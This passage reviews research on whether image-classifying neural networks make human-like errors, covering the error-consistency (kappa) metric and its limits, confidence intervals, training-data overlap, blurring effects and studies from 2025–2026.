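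Kappa depends only on whether each answer is right. If a person mistakes a cat for a dog and a network mistakes it for a truck, this counts as agreement. Xu and colleagues therefore also measure how often two observers give the same answer when both are wrong.

#### The penalty for being better

Kappa corrects for accuracy but still depends on it, as Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann said when they introduced it. Two observers cannot agree on more than $1-|a_1-a_2|$ of the images. Take a person who is right on 70 of 100 images and a model that is right on 95. The closest possible match is for all 5 of the model's errors to fall among the person's 30. The two then agree on 75 images. Chance agreement happens to be 68% again, so the highest possible kappa is

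$$\kappa_{\max}=\frac{0.75-0.68}{1-0.68}\approx 0.22$$

So this model scores lower than the observers in the previous example, who shared only 8 errors out of 20, even though its every error is also a human error. A model that is never wrong scores exactly 0, whatever the person does. The low score reflects a real mismatch with people, but the difference in accuracy already shows that mismatch, so a reader who takes kappa to measure something separate will count it twice.

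Wolff and colleagues used the recorded human answers to calculate which images across the whole benchmark an ideal model would have to get right and wrong to agree with people as closely as possible. The highest attainable error consistency is 0.674, and a model can reach it only with an accuracy of about 67%. As accuracy approaches 100%, the best possible score falls to 0. The average error consistency between people is 0.43. A model can agree with people more closely than that by following the majority on each image.

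### How precise is kappa?

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann had simulated the values of kappa that unrelated observers would produce. These simulations show whether a score is better than chance, but not whether two models' scores really differ. The 2021 ranking gave each model a single number without a confidence interval. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) corrected this in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, which Brendel supervised jointly with two others.

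They obtain the confidence interval by bootstrapping. From a list of, say, 400 trials, they draw 400 at random, allowing repeats, and calculate kappa again. They repeat this thousands of times, and the interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the kappa values. For the 2021 benchmark, they carried the resampling through all the averaging steps up to the final score.

They also interpret kappa as the probability that one observer copies the other. If, on each image, the second observer copies the first observer's result (right or wrong) with probability $p$ and otherwise answers independently, and the two are equally accurate, then kappa equals $p$. In the example above, the second observer would copy a quarter of the results and the other three quarters would agree at the chance rate, so the overall agreement would be $0.25+0.75\times0.68=0.76$, as before.

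Researchers can use the copying model to simulate an experiment before running it. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of observers with a true kappa of 0.5 and found that even with 400 trials, the interval was about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the whole difference between people and machines in the 2021 results. Intervals are widest around a kappa of 0.5, so those for most comparisons between people and models should be somewhat narrower. But many of the 2021 comparisons used fewer than 400 trials. Kappa is calculated separately for each level of distortion, so when 1,280 trials cover eight levels, each calculation uses only 160.

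Averaging over 17 datasets makes the final scores considerably more precise, and the main finding of 2021 held up. People agree with one another more than any of the 52 models agrees with them. The order of the models is less certain, because every model's interval overlapped its neighbours' intervals. Overlap does not prove that two models are equal, especially when both saw the same images, but the data give no good reason to rank one neighbour above the other.

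Klein and colleagues also compared the original ranking with the ranking from each of 10,000 resamplings, using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. The average was 0.88. They describe this as an 88% chance that a pair keeps its order, but by their own definition it means that 94% of pairs keep their order and 6% swap. About 80 of the 1,326 pairs would therefore swap in a typical resampling. The ranking can reliably tell strong models from weak ones, but not choose between two that are close together.

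The same problem affects Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by how closely they resemble the brain and uses the 2021 human data for part of its behavioural score. Klein and colleagues did not have the networks' answers to individual images, so they simulated them with the copying model, assuming that each network's accuracy was in the middle of the mathematically possible range. A model trained with CLIP's method came first, but the intervals of the others were so wide that any of the top ten could have been second. These intervals are estimates because they depend on the assumed accuracies.

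#### What to do in future experiments

Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials for each observer, human or machine. Accuracy should be around 75% and no higher than 90%, because with very few errors kappa becomes unstable and tends to be too low. At 75%, people also get enough right to stay motivated. Klein and colleagues also recommend always reporting confidence intervals and testing whether differences are statistically significant. *LAION-C*, which Klein and Brendel co-wrote, had reported error consistency without confidence intervals.

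They also say that kappa is easiest to interpret when people are right half of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the advice to aim for 75%. They prefer one half because chance agreement is then 50% whatever the model's accuracy, and kappa equals the share of people's results that the model copies. At other levels of human accuracy, the model's own accuracy distorts the score. Suppose people are right 80% of the time, and two models each copy a fifth of their results. If one model is 60% accurate overall and the other 90%, their kappas are about 0.15 and 0.25, whereas both would be 0.20 if people were right half of the time.

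Klein and colleagues suggest that this would make kappa independent of differences in accuracy. It does so only partly, because a very accurate model makes too few errors to share many of a person's. If people are right 50% of the time, a model that is right 95% of the time can share at most a tenth of their errors, and its kappa cannot exceed 0.10.

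## Reading the results on accuracy and shared errors

For *Partial success*, Geirhos and colleagues tested 24 standard ImageNet CNNs and 28 models that differed from them in training method, architecture or amount of data. On most of the 17 OOD datasets, the best models matched or beat people who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds. Earlier CNNs had fallen well short of people on such pictures. The table shows some of these models, with human scores that Wolff and colleagues later reported for the same benchmark.

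| Observer | Training images | OOD accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 0.829 | 0.169 |
| Large vision transformer | 14 million | 0.733 | 0.206 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 0.708 | 0.281 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 0.559 | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50, strongest adversarial training | 1.3 million | 0.501 | 0.240 |
| AlexNet | 1.3 million | 0.434 | 0.165 |

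Noisy Student, a large CNN that learned mostly from labels produced by another network, was the most accurate model by a wide margin, yet only seven of the 52 models had lower error consistency with people. CLIP was 12 percentage points less accurate and had the highest error consistency with people of any model, though this was still far below the error consistency between one person and another.

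Part of this contrast arises because being more accurate than people lowers the highest score a model can get. Noisy Student's accuracy difference, an average of squared gaps, was 0.040, so its accuracy typically differed from a person's by about 20 percentage points. CLIP's differed by about 15. If a person is right 70% of the time, a model that is right 90% of the time cannot score above 0.41, and one that is right 85% of the time cannot score above 0.58. These limits are rough, since the gaps vary between datasets and people are sometimes more accurate. Noisy Student's 0.169 is well below either limit, so its errors do fall on different pictures from people's.

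The average also combines two different patterns. On twelve datasets, including greyscale, low contrast, rotation and noise, models were more accurate than people, and the more robust models were no more consistent with people than the others. On the remaining five (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred photographs), people were still more accurate, and a model's accuracy predicted its error consistency almost perfectly.

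The same arithmetic probably explains some of this split. Where people are ahead, a model that improves gets closer to human accuracy, which raises the highest score it can get. If a person names 80% of the sketches, a model that names 40% cannot score above 0.29, but one that names 75% could reach 0.86. Where models are already ahead, further improvement lowers the highest possible score. A higher maximum doesn't raise the score by itself, so the progress on the five datasets is real. But the lack of progress on the other twelve is weaker evidence than it seems that robust models work differently from people.

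### What made models more or less human-like

The size of the training set had the clearest effect. In a regression across the 52 models, those trained on more data than ImageNet were more accurate and more consistent with people. Vision transformers also had higher error consistency than CNNs. But the regression accounts for only about half of the variation in error consistency, and the models are not independent cases, since six of those trained on more data are versions of a single design. Geirhos and colleagues had "mixed feelings" about the result, because neuroscience offers many ideas for making machine vision more human-like and adding data used none of them.

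Self-supervised training, in which a network learns from images without labels, made almost no difference. This was disappointing because people also learn to recognise new objects without hundreds of labelled examples. Of the eight self-supervised networks, only the three trained with SimCLR did noticeably better, and only on images that were noisy, low in contrast or reduced to fine detail. SimCLR crops, recolours and blurs its training images. Ordinary networks trained with labels on images altered the same way did just as well, so the benefit came from the alterations.

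Stronger adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples, made a ResNet-50 a less reliable classifier but a modestly better model of human errors. The network relied more on shape but coped worse with random distortions. Turning the picture by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%. From the weakest to the strongest setting, overall accuracy fell from 0.545 to 0.501, while error consistency rose from 0.178 to 0.240, higher than for any of the 24 standard CNNs.

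CLIP differed from the standard networks in its data, its training objective and its architecture, so Geirhos and colleagues tried to find out which of these mattered:

- *Amount of data.* Noisy Student had 300 million images and a low error consistency, so a large training set is not enough. The comparison is imperfect because Noisy Student's labels came from a network and CLIP's from text on the web.
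- *Better labels.* About 6% of ImageNet labels are wrong. The researchers had CLIP relabel all 1.3 million images and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, which brought no real improvement.
- *Training on images with text.* A ResNet-50 trained by CLIP's method did very badly on OOD images, so the method alone is not enough either. It seemed to help only in combination with a vision transformer.

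None of these tests separates the effect of the amount of training data from the effect of its content. Noisy Student and CLIP were trained on different images, and *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) cites later work that attributes CLIP's performance mainly to which images it was trained on.

#### A test of the shortcut explanation

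Most of the models agreed with one another far more than with people. On sketches, standard CNNs, self-supervised networks, adversarially trained networks and vision transformers made much the same errors. Geirhos and colleagues suggested that they had all learned the same shortcuts from ImageNet. If so, two architectures trained on the same images should share more errors than one architecture trained on two sets of images. A flexible network should also share more errors with ResNet-50 than a BagNet does, because a BagNet's small patches prevent it from using many of the shortcuts. The table gives each network's error consistency with a standard ResNet-50.

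| Compared with ResNet-50 | Sketches | Stylised | Edges | Silhouettes | Cue conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, same training images | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50, stylised training images | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Small vision transformer | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet with 9-pixel patches | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

Both predictions hold on all five datasets, though one holds only narrowly for silhouettes and the other only narrowly for cue conflict. Differences in accuracy may again exaggerate the effect. The network trained on stylised images presumably classifies far more of the stylised test pictures correctly than the standard one does, which alone would lower their score. Sketches are a fairer test, and the gap is still large there (0.74 versus 0.44). The result suggests that training images influence errors more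 than the choice between two CNN architectures does. It doesn't show that shortcuts are the reason, since nobody identified the cues that the networks shared.

### Have the models seen these pictures before?

A larger training set is also more likely to contain images like those in the test. Geirhos and colleagues thought that CLIP's training data probably included few of their exact distortions, but more greyscale and low-contrast images than ImageNet does. If so, the test no longer compares people and machines on images that are new to both.

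Mayilvahanan and colleagues, with Brendel as last author, investigated this using LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million images with text from the web. It contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in a standard test set of sketches, while ImageNet contained near-duplicates of 0.04%. CLIP correctly classified 35% of the sketches that had no close counterpart in its training data and up to 69% of those that had a duplicate there. This correlation doesn't show that the duplicates improved accuracy, because a sketch with many lookalikes online may also be typical and therefore easy to classify.

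They therefore removed the lookalikes and trained CLIP again. Let $s(t,x)$ be the similarity of test image $t$ and training image $x$, as measured by the internal representations of another CLIP model. For every test image, they deleted each LAION image that was more similar to it than anything in ImageNet:

$$\text{delete } x \text{ if } s(t,x)>\max_{z\,\in\,\text{ImageNet}} s(t,z)\text{ for some test image } t$$

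The retrained model did worse on some test sets, but its overall performance remained high. Close copies of the test images therefore cannot be the main reason for CLIP's success. The experiment does not rule out a broader kind of familiarity, because the reduced collection could still contain many sketches that were not too close to any test image. The experiment also covered sketches, artistic renditions and ordinary photographs, but not the noise and contrast changes that make up much of the 2021 benchmark.

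#### Six artificial distortions

Li and colleagues took the opposite approach with LAION-C and made distortions that rarely occur on the web. They tested 58 vision models, two multimodal models and the 19 people on the six distortions, each at five strengths. The scores below are percentages averaged over the five strengths.

| Distortion | Effect on the picture | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
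| Mosaic | Replaces tiles with small pictures of similar colour | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Glitched | Shifts regions sideways and separates the colours | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws it in short coloured strokes | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Geometric shapes | Covers it with overlapping figures | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | Covers it with scraps of other photographs | 35.7 | 53.4 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Lightens and darkens alternate squares | 63.4 | 98.6 |

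The best single model averaged 67.5%, against 55.2% for the best people and 47.0% for people on average. Each person saw only two of the distortions, so the 55.2% combines the best performers on each and, if anything, overstates how well the best people did. A standard ResNet-50 scored 19.9%. Models lead people most where something covers the object or disrupts the lighting, and hardly at all where the distortion breaks up the whole picture.

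Familiarity is a poor explanation for these scores, but it is unclear what information the models used instead. At the highest strength, the stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models identify it from what remains of the background. That would be a shortcut, even though it works on pictures unlike those in training. The pictures do contain more information than people extract from them. One model's accuracy on vertical lines rose from 51.2% to 93.6% after it was trained on the distortions themselves.

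Error consistency between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4 according to the paper's text, and from 0.15 to 0.45 according to a figure caption. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models succeed by "super-human strategies" and that a higher score on such tests now indicates less human-like vision. Their results do not fully support this conclusion. They collected only one human answer per image, so they could not measure how much people agree with each other on these images. If human agreement were close to the 0.43 of the 2021 benchmark, a model at 0.4 would be nearly as consistent with a person as another person is. The range also matches the one for older models, as they note, which suggests that models had become no more human-like, but not that they had become less so. The penalty for exceeding human accuracy also applies here.

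### The effect of blurring

Before 2025, the model with the highest error consistency was Imagen, an image generator that Google researchers turned into a classifier in 2023. It scored 0.31 and chose shape over texture 99% of the time. Its success seemed to support the theory that the brain recognises objects using an internal model of how images arise. But Imagen shrinks every picture from 224 to 64 pixels across before processing it, which removes fine detail. Wolff and colleagues asked whether this shrinking could explain the result.

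The researchers blurred or shrank the test pictures before showing them to a large CLIP-type model, whose weights they left unchanged. The human answers still came from people who had seen the original pictures.

| Observer | Error consistency | Choice of shape | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-type model, original pictures | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Same model, pictures shrunk to 64 pixels | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
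| Same model, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Blurring cut the remaining gap to people from 0.12, for Imagen, to 0.06. Almost every other model the team tested also improved with blur, until too much blur lowered the score again. Wolff and colleagues suggest that blurring helps because the human eye and early visual system also filter out fine detail, especially when a picture appears only briefly. Earlier researchers had measured how much contrast people need to detect stripes of different widths. The blur that gave the highest score, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 pixels, is also close to the one that best matches the human curve from those measurements at 200 milliseconds. Filtering the pictures with the human curve itself gave an error consistency of 0.365.

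This match is better evidence than the benchmark scores because the human curve comes from separate experiments. The team chose the amount of blur on the same benchmark they used to report the improvement. They also trained a filter directly on the human answers, without keeping any images aside for testing, and it reached 0.38. On their own, these scores could reflect tuning to the test.

Blur seems to have changed which pictures the model gets wrong as well as how many. It lowered accuracy from 0.78 to exactly the human level of 0.72, which makes a higher error consistency possible. But human-level accuracy is not sufficient for high error consistency, since the original CLIP and Imagen both had an accuracy of about 0.71 and an error consistency of only 0.28 and 0.31.

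The study shows that a model doesn't need to be a generator to score as high as Imagen. Generative training may still have an effect, because different models can reach the same score in different ways. The effect of blurring the input is large enough to cast doubt on the 2021 ranking. It raised one model's error consistency by 0.09 without any retraining, while the whole difference between Noisy Student and CLIP was 0.11. Blurring also raised that model's preference for shape from 60% to 96%. Anyone claiming that a training method makes a model see more like a person therefore needs to rule out differences in how much detail reaches the model.

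### Independent studies from 2026

Xu and colleagues regrouped the 2021 data by how difficult it was for people. They measured how far each distortion lowered human accuracy, relative to the spread of scores on undistorted pictures, which let them compare a strong blur with a moderate loss of contrast. They then counted both shared errors and identical wrong answers as agreement, and divided each model's agreement with people by the agreement between people.

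Models that combine vision and language, such as CLIP, did well at all levels of distortion. CNNs resembled people more than vision transformers did under mild distortion, but under severe distortion the order reversed, and on noise and blur the error consistency of CNNs approached zero. The advantage of transformers in the 2021 regression is therefore an average over some conditions that favor them and others that favor CNNs. However, dividing by human agreement does not remove the effect of unequal accuracy, so transformers may have scored lower under mild distortion because they were often more accurate there than the other models. No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other.

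*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on four tasks about Gestalt grouping, the way people organise what they see into wholes. One task used 80 of the silhouettes from the 2018 texture study, along with the answers of its ten participants. Thirty-four models were more accurate than people, and 30 of these shared fewer errors with people than people share with one another. The other four, led by Claude Opus 4.6, reached or passed the human level of shared errors, 0.489, with the strongest scoring between 0.54 and 0.59.

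These four are a counterexample to the idea that higher accuracy makes a model less human-like. Silhouettes were one of the five datasets on which accuracy and shared errors had risen together in 2021, so the result extends that trend to models that are more accurate than people. The scores are imprecise because there are only 80 images, and Athreya and Malladi claim only parity with people. The silhouettes have been public for years, so the newest models may have been trained on them, but that would more easily explain high accuracy than human-like mistakes. It is less clear that the task measures grouping, because a filled silhouette already has a complete outline.

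The other three tasks were picking the odd one out among colours, picking the odd one out among objects, and counting the colours in a scatterplot. Rankings on the four tasks agreed only weakly, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.62. For example, the image-only model that came closest to people on colours was average on objects. A model that makes human-like errors on silhouettes may therefore not make them on other tasks.

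Current multimodal models still fail on some pictures that people find easy. In Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), *Humanity's First Exam*, the five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98% of simple text and picture questions correctly on one try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer correctly on every repeated try and close variant. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.
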